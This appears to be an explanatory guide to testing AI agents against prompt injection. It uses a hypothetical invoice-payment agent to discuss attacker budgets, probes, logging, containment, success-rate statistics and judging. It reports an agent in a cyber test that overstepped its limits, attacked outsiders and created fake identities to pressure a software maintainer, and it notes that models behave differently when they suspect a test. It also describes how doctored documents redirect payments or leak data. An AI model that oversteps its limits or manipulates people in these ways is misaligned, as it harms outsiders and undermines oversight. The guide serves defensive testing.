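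An automated test can also make an agent look secure because the attacker is weak. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna as the attacker, it succeeded only 29% of the time because it often refused to write attacks, while three other models reached at least 50%. One openly available attacker succeeded in only two of 80 AgentDojo scenarios when Kurakin and colleagues tried it on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Most researchers keep their attack software private for fear of misuse, although the AutoDojo team has published its own. Before relying on an automated attacker, a tester should run it against an agent with known weaknesses. If it fails there, its failure against the invoice agent is very weak evidence that the invoice agent is secure.

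The invoice company can combine these methods, running fixed tests after every change and automated adaptive tests before each release. Human testers make the most sense before the agent first goes live, and again if the company gives it a new power such as releasing small payments. The team should add any adaptive attack that succeeds to the private fixed suite, so that they notice if a later change brings the weakness back.

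### Can an adaptive test rank agents?

If a strong enough attacker can make every agent fail, all agents get the same score and the test can't help a company choose between them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace part of this problem to the lack of a natural limit on attacks. In older research on image recognition, an attacker could change each image only slightly, so researchers could compare defences under the same restriction. An attacker who writes text for a language model can usually write anything. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) makes the same point and adds that researchers often compare attacks that had different amounts of computing power or time.

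Evaluators usually respond by setting an attacker budget, a stated limit on the attacker's resources, and applying it to every agent. *AgentSecBench* (2026) defends this for fixed attacks, arguing that comparing two defences is meaningless if one faced a stronger attack. Results from Kurakin and colleagues show how well this works for adaptive attacks. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt within the budget.

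| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

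The objection holds for the bottom four models, which are tied at 1% under the strongest attack, but not for the top three. Gemini 4 Argon leads under every budget, and the next two models stay well ahead of the rest. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the late-2025 competition. Successful attacks kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, yet the order of the models stayed largely the same, so a ranking can stay stable even when no agent is secure.

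The Google figures describe models, not complete agents, because the researchers switched off the defences around Google's models and used harmless goals. They do show that the number of attempts alone doesn't fully define an attacker's budget. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted one attacker in 73% of the scenarios and another in 34%, although both had 150 attempts. Attempts also differ in how much computation they need. In one comparison in *AutoPI* (2026), two graphics processors produced about 100 attempts a minute with one attack method and about two with another, so the paper's main comparison gives each method the same number of generated tokens or hours of processor time.

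An attack success rate measured at one budget, even a fully specified one, is only one point on a curve. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) proposes judging a defence by how slowly attack success rises as the attacker's budget grows. In Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, quoted by Narisetty and colleagues, an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A buyer who saw only the first figure could underestimate the risk from repeated attempts.

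Nasr and colleagues oppose limiting the attacker's computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. In their view, a defence is not secure if an attacker can break it with a day of computing on rented processors. A company can still compare candidate agents under equal limits, then attack the best one much harder before trusting it with payments.

For the invoice agent, the budget should specify the attacking model, the number of attempts, the total cost, and what the attacker knows and sees after each attempt. The threat model provides most of this. An outsider who sends invoices may learn only whether money arrives, and dozens of strange invoices from one address would probably attract attention. The test should still allow more than ten attempts, because the outsider can rent a strong model, build a similar agent and practise on it as often as they can afford before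 sending the first email.

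## Running the tests safely on the whole agent

Google's figures for resistance to adaptive attacks don't cover the tools and permissions around the model, which can block an attack or make it worse. A payment tool that accepts only the account on the supplier's record would stop a doctored invoice from redirecting money. But if the agent also has permission to edit supplier records, the same invoice could get it to change the account on record, which would redirect every later payment meant for that supplier.

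Some model behaviour becomes dangerous only in combination with other parts of the agent. Copying a reference number exactly as printed is correct in a chat window, but in a payment it could carry a message out of the company. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes this change from harmless to risky as particularly important and often overlooked.

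### Probes inside a research assistant

Ghosh and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera describe a framework that uses separate attacker, evaluator and defender software, all embedded in the agent's workflow. Before release, the attacker plants hostile content in a sandboxed copy of the agent and the evaluator measures the effect. The team then places defences at the weakest points, and the evaluator keeps running after release as a monitor. The design also includes an overseer with a view of the whole system, but the researchers left that for future work.

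The framework addresses a common difficulty in testing agents that search for documents. A tester may put a document containing malicious instructions in the agent's library and find no sign of them in the final report. The search may not have returned the document, a ranking step may have discarded it, or the model may have read it and ignored the instructions. The tester can't tell which from the report, so they don't know what protected the agent or whether that protection will still work after the next update.

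The researchers treat the agent as a chain of components and intervene between them. An injection probe is code that intercepts data passed from one component to the next and adds the attack to it, for example to simulate a search returning a doctored document. Evaluation probes at later points check whether the attack still has an effect. Each test scenario specifies one injection point, one or more observation points, the attacker's goal and the rule for scoring success. On the invoice agent, a tester could inject text into the scan reader's output, then check the account number in the model's tool request, in the draft payment and in any note saved to memory.

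Ghosh and colleagues tried this on NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant (AIRA), which writes reports from uploaded documents and web searches. AIRA always searches first, then summarises the sources, then reviews and extends the summary with further searches, and finally writes the report. The researchers put injection probes on the user's request and on the search results, and evaluation probes on the three writing steps. They wrote 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times, which made 2,310 runs and 6,930 measurements. Each measurement was a score from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success).

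When the attack came through search results, the average score fell from 0.38 after the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. Each of the two later steps cut the score by about a third. (The paper reports reductions of 68% and 65%, but those percentages match its scores only if they are the shares that remained.) The same model writes the text at all three steps, so testing it on one summary would have missed this weakening. Attacks in the user's own request did not weaken, scoring 0.42 after the first summary and 0.44 at the end. Many of these asked for harmful content, so they concern misuse by the user more than hijacking. They probably persisted because the user's request sets the topic at every step, whereas planted text has to survive several rewrites.

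The averages make AIRA look safer than it was. At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios. AIRA readily added unrelated links to its reports, including links with the user's details in the URL.

In the prompt for AIRA's last step, the team then told it to leave out links and text unrelated to the topic. This roughly halved the average score on the scenarios it targeted, but at least one attack in each scenario still succeeded completely. The team didn't measure how this instruction affected AIRA's usefulness, a serious omission because a research report needs links to its sources.

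A separate experiment had better results. Adding rules to the prompts and a small model that screens for harmful content cut the success rate of 2,200 attacks from 24.0% to 3.7%, with little loss in completed tasks. But all the attacks were requests from users for harmful content, such as hate speech presented as neuroscience. There is no obvious reason why a model trained to recognise such content would flag a wrong account number, so the invoice company can't expect a similar gain.

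Another language model judged many of the scenarios in the first experiment. On a sample of 99 final reports, its scores matched human labels exactly 76.8% of the time and were within half a point 98% of the time. It was slightly more lenient than the humans. Errors at this rate matter more for a release decision that depends on a few successes than for tracing how an attack spreads.

Testers also use probes to skip defences. Suppose the invoice company's mail filter stops nine in ten doctored invoices, and the rest fool the agent half the time. Attacks would succeed 5% of the time in a test that starts with an email, and 50% of the time in a test that places a probe behind the filter. The company needs the 5% figure to estimate its present risk and the 50% figure to know what happens if an attacker learns to get past the filter.

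AIRA is easier to test than many agents. Its tools only search, so no attack could make it pay or delete anything. It also follows the same steps every time, whereas an agent that chooses its own tools may take a path where nobody placed an evaluation probe. The invoice agent has few enough tools that the team can put a probe on each one.

### What to fix and record before a run

A test result applies to the system that was tested, so the team needs a record of exactly what that system was. Ghosh and colleagues recommend complete traces and tamper-evident logs. For each run, they suggest recording details such as the deployed version, the list of components, the agent's goal and the expected result. For each step, they add the tool call and its arguments, the sources used and whether a guardrail intervened. They published 10,796 traces from their own tests so that other researchers can check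 what AIRA did.

Those fields don't include random seeds, the starting numbers that make a random process repeatable. The researchers instead ran each attack five times to account for chance. Seeds are still worth saving for the software that selects or rewrites attacks. But a company that rents its model often can't reproduce the model's output exactly, so it also needs repeated runs. The table combines the fields from Ghosh and colleagues with items that other tests have shown to matter.

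| Item | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings, and which of the developer's safeguards are on | A supplier's update changes the result and nobody notices |
| Harness | Version, limits on steps, and how it shortens a long history | The agent forgets a restriction when the harness condenses its earlier work |
| Prompts | System prompt, task wording and tool descriptions | A mistake in the task looks like a fault in the agent |
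| Tools and data | Versions, starting memory and a copy of the test records | A note left by one test affects the next |
| Permissions and network | What the login can do and which addresses the agent can actually reach | A test that everyone believes is offline reaches the internet |
| Randomness | Seeds where available, and the number of repeats | One lucky run passes for a secure agent |
| Actions | Every tool call with its arguments, result and time, including refused calls | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent did |

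Testers should fill in the network entry by trying to connect, because a configuration file shows only the intended access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The test instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a group of tests that had also been online, and the fourth case, from January 2026, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. An accurate record of each test's network access would have made the search far smaller.

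Full logs also let investigators replay a run, as long as the logs include any summary that the harness gives the model in place of its earlier work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used such summaries to investigate an incident in one of its own tests.

### The July 2026 test in Britain

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models, in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

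In ten of the runs, the institute counted a total of 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, although it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

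This was misbehaviour rather than hijacking, because nobody had planted instructions for the agent. It took these actions while pursuing the task its testers had set. The episode fits what NIST, NSA and CISA call a control incident, and it would not count towards an attack success rate. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published in October, treats the agent's failure to respect limits as a contributing cause, but says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, reports that the unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. It adds that open internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

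The test's design contributed too. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. The testers hadn't told the agent to leave outsiders alone, because they didn't think a model with safety training needed that instruction.

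An instruction not to attack would probably have helped, but not reliably. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation and edited the summary of the agent's earlier work. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Such an instruction would normally appear in the system prompt, where it might be more effective, but a tester who relies on it alone is taking a considerable risk.

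The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but the alert did not come until the 28th. Security staff noticed traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because the evaluation had no monitoring of its own. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning might not have been enough either. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate incident that Anthropic had analysed earlier. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour there, because the model's faulty reasoning would have justified its actions. A rule that blocks connections to unapproved addresses applies regardless of the model's reasoning.

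The agents also affected one another's runs. One left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This is a safety problem, and also a measurement problem because attempts that share accounts and advice are not independent.

### What two governments ask of testers

The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary. They are meant for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The ten practices cover incident preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They also cover near-misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become control incidents.

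*Securing AI testing environments*, which Australia published on 12 November 2026, covers tests of AI in cyber security work, especially where an agent can run code or use credentials, or where testers have turned off the model's safeguards. It uses "AI testing harness" to mean the controls and monitoring around such a test, not the harness that runs the agent. The main demands overlap, and the last column of the table below applies them to the invoice agent.

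| Subject | Australian guidance | NIST, NSA and CISA | On the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Model how the agent could misuse tools, permissions and the network | Use infrastructure once and discard it; allow only listed network addresses, through a monitored gateway | Build a fresh copy for each batch of tests, with no route to the bank |
| Credentials | Limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly | Give access only to what the task needs | Create a test login that expires the same day |
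| Monitoring and logs | Plan monitoring and human oversight | Watch for unexpected activity, secure the monitors themselves, and keep evidence | Store logs where the agent can't write |
| Stopping | Test the emergency shutdown | Build ways to block or end activity rapidly; check containment before restarting | Name someone who can stop a run, and practise it |
| Reporting | Learn from incidents and improve later tests | Contact affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly | Know in advance whom to call if a test email reaches a real supplier |

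Both governments call for controls beyond instructions to the model. The Australian guidance warns against relying only on prompts or built-in safeguards. NIST, NSA and CISA tell testers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and to test their controls before relying on them. They advise using AI systems to test those controls only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems. The same caution makes sense for the automated attackers that revise injections, since each is a capable model instructed to get past a defence.

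The full list would be excessive for a small company testing an agent with three or four tools. The company doesn't need a severity scale for incidents to check whether an invoice can make the agent change an account number. It does need isolation, because in a hijacking test the tester tries to make the agent do harm. If the test copy still has the live payment login, a successful attack sends real money to an account number the tester made up, which might belong to someone.

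### Realism and containment

AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and a test without it could underestimate what a model can do. After the incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its testing, having tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. Internet access now needs a justification each time. This makes the tests somewhat less realistic, but the old arrangement relied largely on the model's restraint to protect outsiders.

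A sandbox alone doesn't make a test safe. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that running an agent's tool calls in an isolated environment limits what the model can reach. In July, the agents reached the public without breaking out of their sandbox. It separated them from the institute's other systems, but the testers had left an internet connection open, and the agents used it.

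Testers can remove the danger almost entirely by simulating everything. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used Petri, a tool in which language models invent the results of the agent's actions, so no command reaches a real computer. GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. However, a model may notice that its environment is simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay of the July incident because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessors partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

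Such suspicion can distort a result in either direction. A model may behave unusually well because it thinks testers are watching, or it may be more willing to attack people because it thinks they are invented, as Mythos 5 did when it dismissed a real maintainer as a persona. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has said that it is in one. Good behaviour is less reliable evidence, because an agent that refuses a planted instruction when the supplier is called "Test Company 1" might follow it if the supplier had an ordinary name.

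The invoice company has an easier choice between realism and containment than the institute because the two mostly concern different parts of its system. Attacks arrive through invoices, supplier records and memory, so these should look real, with believable names, untidy scans and a normal mixture of requests. Attacks do harm through payments and network connections, which the company can replace with stand-ins that accept each request, record it and return the usual reply. The test should use the harness, prompts and tool descriptions that will go live. The test login should have the same permissions over the copied records as the live login has over the real ones, or the test will miss excessive permissions.

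Ghosh and colleagues recommend cutting the test environment off from all other networks, but a company that rents its model must let the harness reach the model's supplier. The gateway can allow that address and refuse all others. Before the first attack, someone should try to open an outside web page from inside the copy to check that the gateway blocks it, then stop the agent halfway through an invoice to check that the stop works.

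## Measuring the results

When the runs are over, the invoice company has a log of what its agent did with each invoice and has to turn it into a few numbers. Test suites for agents mostly report three rates:

- attack success rate = attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal ÷ all attack attempts
- utility without attack = legitimate tasks completed ÷ legitimate tasks tried, with no attack present
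- utility under attack = legitimate tasks completed ÷ legitimate tasks tried, with an attack present

Suppose the team gives 20 clean invoices and 20 doctored ones to two agents, one of which refuses everything.

| Agent | Attack success rate | Utility without attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every invoice | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Does its job | 1 of 20 (5%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

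The first agent's perfect score on attack success rate is worthless because the agent drafts no payments. The second agent's fall from 95% to 80% also matters, because an attacker who can't steal from the company may still be able to stop it from paying its suppliers.

One run can count towards both the attack success rate and utility under attack, as the mango case would. A team could instead count a task as complete only if the attack failed. Either convention works, as long as the team reports which one it used.

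Dehghantanha's March 2026 paper on the attack surface of agents defines two further rates. The Unsafe Action Rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent takes an action that violates policy. The Policy Adherence Rate is the share of all the agent's actions that comply with policy. The same behaviour can look very different under the two rates. If the agent takes five actions on each of 40 invoices, and one action on each of four invoices breaks a rule, the Unsafe Action Rate is 10% and the Policy Adherence Rate is 98%. The Unsafe Action Rate is the safer guide for a release decision, partly because an agent can raise its adherence rate by taking more harmless actions, such as looking up every supplier twice.

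### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who can send one invoice can usually send another. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Actual results can differ widely from this formula's predictions, as they did for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The table compares the predictions with the success rates given in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

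| Attempts | Same independent chance every time | Reported | Two kinds of scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% | 63% |

The figures come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, for which Gray Swan chose contest attacks that had worked on several models. Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to coding tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, but Anthropic's system card for the model reports different results for those tests. When the model reasoned at length before acting, the results were 0.3% with one attempt and 10.0% with 200.

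At ten attempts, the formula slightly overestimates the attack success rate. At a hundred, it predicts that attacks will succeed against almost every target, but more than a third of the targets resisted them all. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%. The average success rate for one attempt is then 4.7%, and the last column shows that this hypothetical mixture fits the reported figures closely. Attempts may also be similar to each other, so that whatever stops one also stops the next.

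Many other mixtures would fit the three numbers equally well, and the main concern is the 37% of scenarios that look harmless. If attacks on those scenarios succeeded once in 5,000 attempts, the figure for a hundred attempts would hardly change, but an attacker with 10,000 attempts would break most of them. Because success rates vary across scenarios, the formula overstates the average success of repeated attempts. However, an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. The team therefore has to measure success at the number of attempts it cares about, because it can't calculate this from a single-attempt rate.

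### Newer models

Scores have improved greatly since Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a later Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The detailed figures below are therefore for a model one version old.

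For Fable 5.1 with extended reasoning on, the table gives two rates that people often confuse. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, and the scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The safeguards in the last column include "probes" that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and, in the browser test, a check on the agent's actions.

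| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

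The first row shows unevenness more clearly than the Opus 4.5 figures do. If every attempt had the same 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts at each scenario would almost certainly have broken all 40, but nine held. In the second row, the stronger attacker broke all but two of the same 40 scenarios, so at least seven of those nine had held only because the first attacker wasn't good enough.

Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it then attacked. A criminal who had never seen the invoice agent would have a harder time.

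The coding figures also mostly describe Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.1, because Opus 4.8 answers when a filter for dangerous cyber requests blocks Fable 5.1. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. That result is relevant to someone studying Fable 5.1 alone, but a company buying the service also gets the fallback model, so the 9.26% attack success rate is the relevant one for the company.

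### What a zero can prove

If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. At a true rate of 3%, 100 independent attacks would all fail about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05), so the upper limit is about 3% with 95% confidence. When no attack succeeds, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 independent trials without a success, and for 0.1% it needs about 3,000.

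The upper limit for 100 trials assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the company reaches 100 by running ten doctored invoices ten times each. If repeats of an invoice always turned out the same way, they would add no information beyond the first ten trials, and the upper limit would be 26%. Real repeats vary somewhat, so the right limit lies between 26% and the limit for 100 independent trials.

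Fable 5.1 had a perfect score in the browser, but the upper limit on its attack success rate depends on whether repeated attempts in the same scenario are independent. The test made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper limit would be 0.27%. Counting each scenario once gives 2.7%. Neither limit applies to attacks unlike the ones in the test.

Small differences also need careful interpretation. In the computer-use test, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5, a gap that Anthropic treats as indistinguishable from noise. In Anthropic's earlier card, adding safeguards to Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to raise its failures on the same kind of task from 85.7% to 92.9% at 200 attempts. Those percentages match 12 and 13 of 14 scenarios, so the apparent harm is a difference of one scenario.

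Dehghantanha recommends a fixed budget for each route of attack, for example 100 trials each, and a confidence interval around every rate. The paper suggests computing the interval by bootstrap, which means drawing many random samples from the results and measuring how much the rate varies. This method fails in the most important case here, when no attack succeeds. If all 100 trials are failures, every sample contains only failures, and the interval runs from zero to zero. The three-divided-by-trials rule gives a more sensible upper limit of 3%.

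The budget of 100 trials is also too small for another of the paper's suggestions, that a new version should fail if its Unsafe Action Rate rises by more than two percentage points on any route. Five violations in 100 trials give an interval of roughly 2% to 11%, so a two-point change could easily be chance. A team would need around 2,200 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7%. A small company may reasonably investigate any rise, but a steady score from 100 trials doesn't prove that nothing got worse.

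Repeated trials are comparable only if the recorded settings stay the same and, as Dehghantanha advises, the team resets the agent's state each time. Even specialists can miss a changed setting. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan's earlier results for some Claude 5 models "without thinking" came from runs with thinking switched on, because the service had changed its default and the test software hadn't set the option explicitly.

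### Who decides whether an attack worked

Counting successful attacks requires a way to judge each attempt. A program that checks the account number on each draft payment costs almost nothing to run, gives the same answer every time, and can't be manipulated by text in the invoice. But it detects only what its author thought to look for, so a check on the account number will miss a supplier list that the agent copied into the payment reference.

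A language model used as a judge can recognise a leaked fact that has been reworded or decide whether a reply concealed what the agent had done. It can also misread a run, and AgentDojo warns that it could fall for the same injection as the agent. NVIDIA's judge exactly matched human labels about three-quarters of the time. People handle ambiguous cases best, but they are slow and sometimes disagree.

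Dehghantanha recommends that testers use fixed checks of tool requests, changed files and network traffic where they can, and an independent model to grade the results where they can't. The system under test should never grade itself. People should then review 10% to 20% of the automatic labels, spread across the routes of attack. A partly successful attack counts as a failure of the agent unless the report states otherwise.

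When few attacks succeed, a judge with a small error rate can report more false successes than real ones. If ten of 1,000 attacks succeed, a judge that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 2% of the 990 failures will report about 29 successes, or 2.9% instead of the true 1%. About two-thirds of the reported successes are false positives. Even if the team fixed the agent so that every attack failed, the same judge would still report a 2% success rate.

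If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (2.9% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%), or about 1%. The result is sensitive to the false alarm rate, which the team has to estimate from a limited number of human checks. If the real rate were 2.5% instead of 2%, the estimate would fall by about half. With only 29 flagged runs, it is better to have a person read them all. That removes the false alarms but doesn't find the missed success. A random check of 100 unflagged runs would probably not find it either, because it is one run among 971.

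Anthropic's browser tests show how grading errors can affect a low attack success rate. Anthropic reported that new safeguards for its Chrome extension cut attack success against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, with each figure based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the browser tests in Anthropic's system card. The company said it caught nearly every successful attack but sometimes raised false alarms. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of failed attacks as successes, most of the remaining 1.4% would be error. False alarms make the agent look less secure than it is, which is better than making it look more secure. By September 2026, Anthropic was using a program to check whether attacks in its browser test succeeded.

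Changing the judge can also change old scores. *Gray Swan*, an online summary of the company's work on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Gray Swan and Anthropic corrected grading problems in the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Scores from before and after such a correction aren't directly comparable.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose attacks succeed in six of the invoice company's 120 test cases, for an average of 5%. If all six are among the 20 cases where the attacker tries to change the bank account, the success rate is 30% for that goal and zero for the other five. An attacker who wants money will try to change the bank account, so the 5% average understates the risk from that attacker.

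An overall success rate can also hide differences between scenarios. Fable 5.1's 2.64% rate in the browser test came from 29 successful attempts, all in ten of the 110 scenarios. Within those ten, the rate was 29%. In the computer-use test, all five successful attempts against Opus 5 occurred in one scenario, where the rate was 2.5% instead of the reported 0.18%. Fewer attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, but they were spread over two scenarios, so it did better than Opus 5 on the share of attempts that succeeded and worse on the share of scenarios with at least one success.

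The agent's setting can matter even more. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Averaging the results from the two settings would mislead a company that uses the agent in either one.

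A team should report results for the worst goal and the worst scenario alongside the average, with the number of trials for each. The worst of many small groups will look bad partly by chance, so it is worth rerunning that group with new trials before drawing conclusions.

### Why rates from different tests don't compare

Published single-attempt results for Opus 4.5 cover a wide range, though the model is the same throughout.

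| Test of Opus 4.5 | What makes it different | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome extension, without safeguards | The attacker combines many techniques known to work | 8.0% |
| Agent Red Teaming benchmark | The attacks had already worked on several models | 4.7% |
| Late-2025 competition | People of all skill levels took part, and the agent also had to hide the harm | 0.5% |
| Shade, coding | Automated attacker, extended reasoning on | 0.3% |
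| Shade, operating a computer | Automated attacker, extended reasoning on | 0.0% |

A supplier could truthfully quote any of these. An agent that paid a criminal and then mentioned the payment would usually have passed under the competition rules that Gray Swan describes.

Tests also differ in which attacks they include when calculating the success rate. In its Opus 4.5 browser test, Anthropic counted only the attacks each model encountered, since models may take different routes through a website. If an agent reads 40 of 100 pages containing planted attacks and follows the malicious instructions on four, the attack success rate is 10% by this method and 4% if every planted attack counts. The higher rate is a better measure of the model's resistance, while the lower rate better reflects what happened to the whole agent in that test.

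Comparing only the models' rankings doesn't help either, because the rankings can change with the attacker. On coding tasks, Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 with the original Shade attacker (2.68% compared with 9.26%), but much worse with the stronger attacker on the same 40 scenarios (90.93% compared with 56.87%). A company comparing agents has to run them all through the same test, with the same attacker budget and judge.

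### What others need to repeat the result

Dehghantanha asks for reports to include hashes of the agent's prompts and policies, in addition to the versions, tools and seeds the team has already recorded. A hash is a short code computed from a file. By comparing hashes, a reader can confirm that two teams used the same text without either team publishing it. Dehghantanha also recommends releasing the attack prompts, the test documents, the software that runs the agent and the scripts that calculate the scores. A company with a private test set will not want to publish its attacks, but it can keep them for an auditor.

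The seeds and versions let another team rerun the test. To interpret the score, readers also need the counts behind each percentage, the definition of success, the number of attempts per case, the attacker's knowledge and the judge's known errors. For the invoice agent, a usable result might read like this:

> We made 20 attempts on each of 120 cases. The agent drafted a payment to the attacker's account in 12 of 2,400 attempts (0.5%). All 12 came from two of the 120 cases (1.7%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 6%), and in the worse of the two, nine of 20 attempts succeeded. The attacker knew the agent's tools and learned after each attempt whether it had worked. A program checked every draft against a separate list of accounts, and a person read all 12 successful runs. The agent correctly processed 94% of clean invoices and 90% of doctored ones.

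## Scoring the findings and deciding on release

In the invoice company's tests, 12 of 2,400 attempts produced a draft to the attacker's account, a rate of 0.5%. Suppose that in the same tests, text in an invoice also distorted the agent's summary for the accounts department 20% of the time. Judged by success rate alone, the distorted summaries would be a problem 40 times as large.

Ranking the two problems by cost reverses that order. If 200 doctored invoices arrive in a year, about 40 summaries will be wrong, and correcting each might take €10 of a clerk's time, or €400 in all. Only one invoice, on average, will produce a draft payment to the attacker's account. If that payment is for €20,000 and the accountant approves it, the company loses 50 times what it loses on the bad summaries. The accountant would have to catch 98% of such drafts for the two problems to cost the same.

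Companies rarely know these figures, least of all how many attacks to expect. Security teams often use severity scores instead, which rank flaws but don't predict losses.

### How AIVSS builds a score

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) rates a flaw in an agent from 0 to 10. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March. In mid-2026, the security company Spektion still listed 0.8 as the current version and described the system as early-stage. AIVSS has its own ten risk categories, so a team that files its findings under ASI01 to ASI10 will need OWASP's conversion table.

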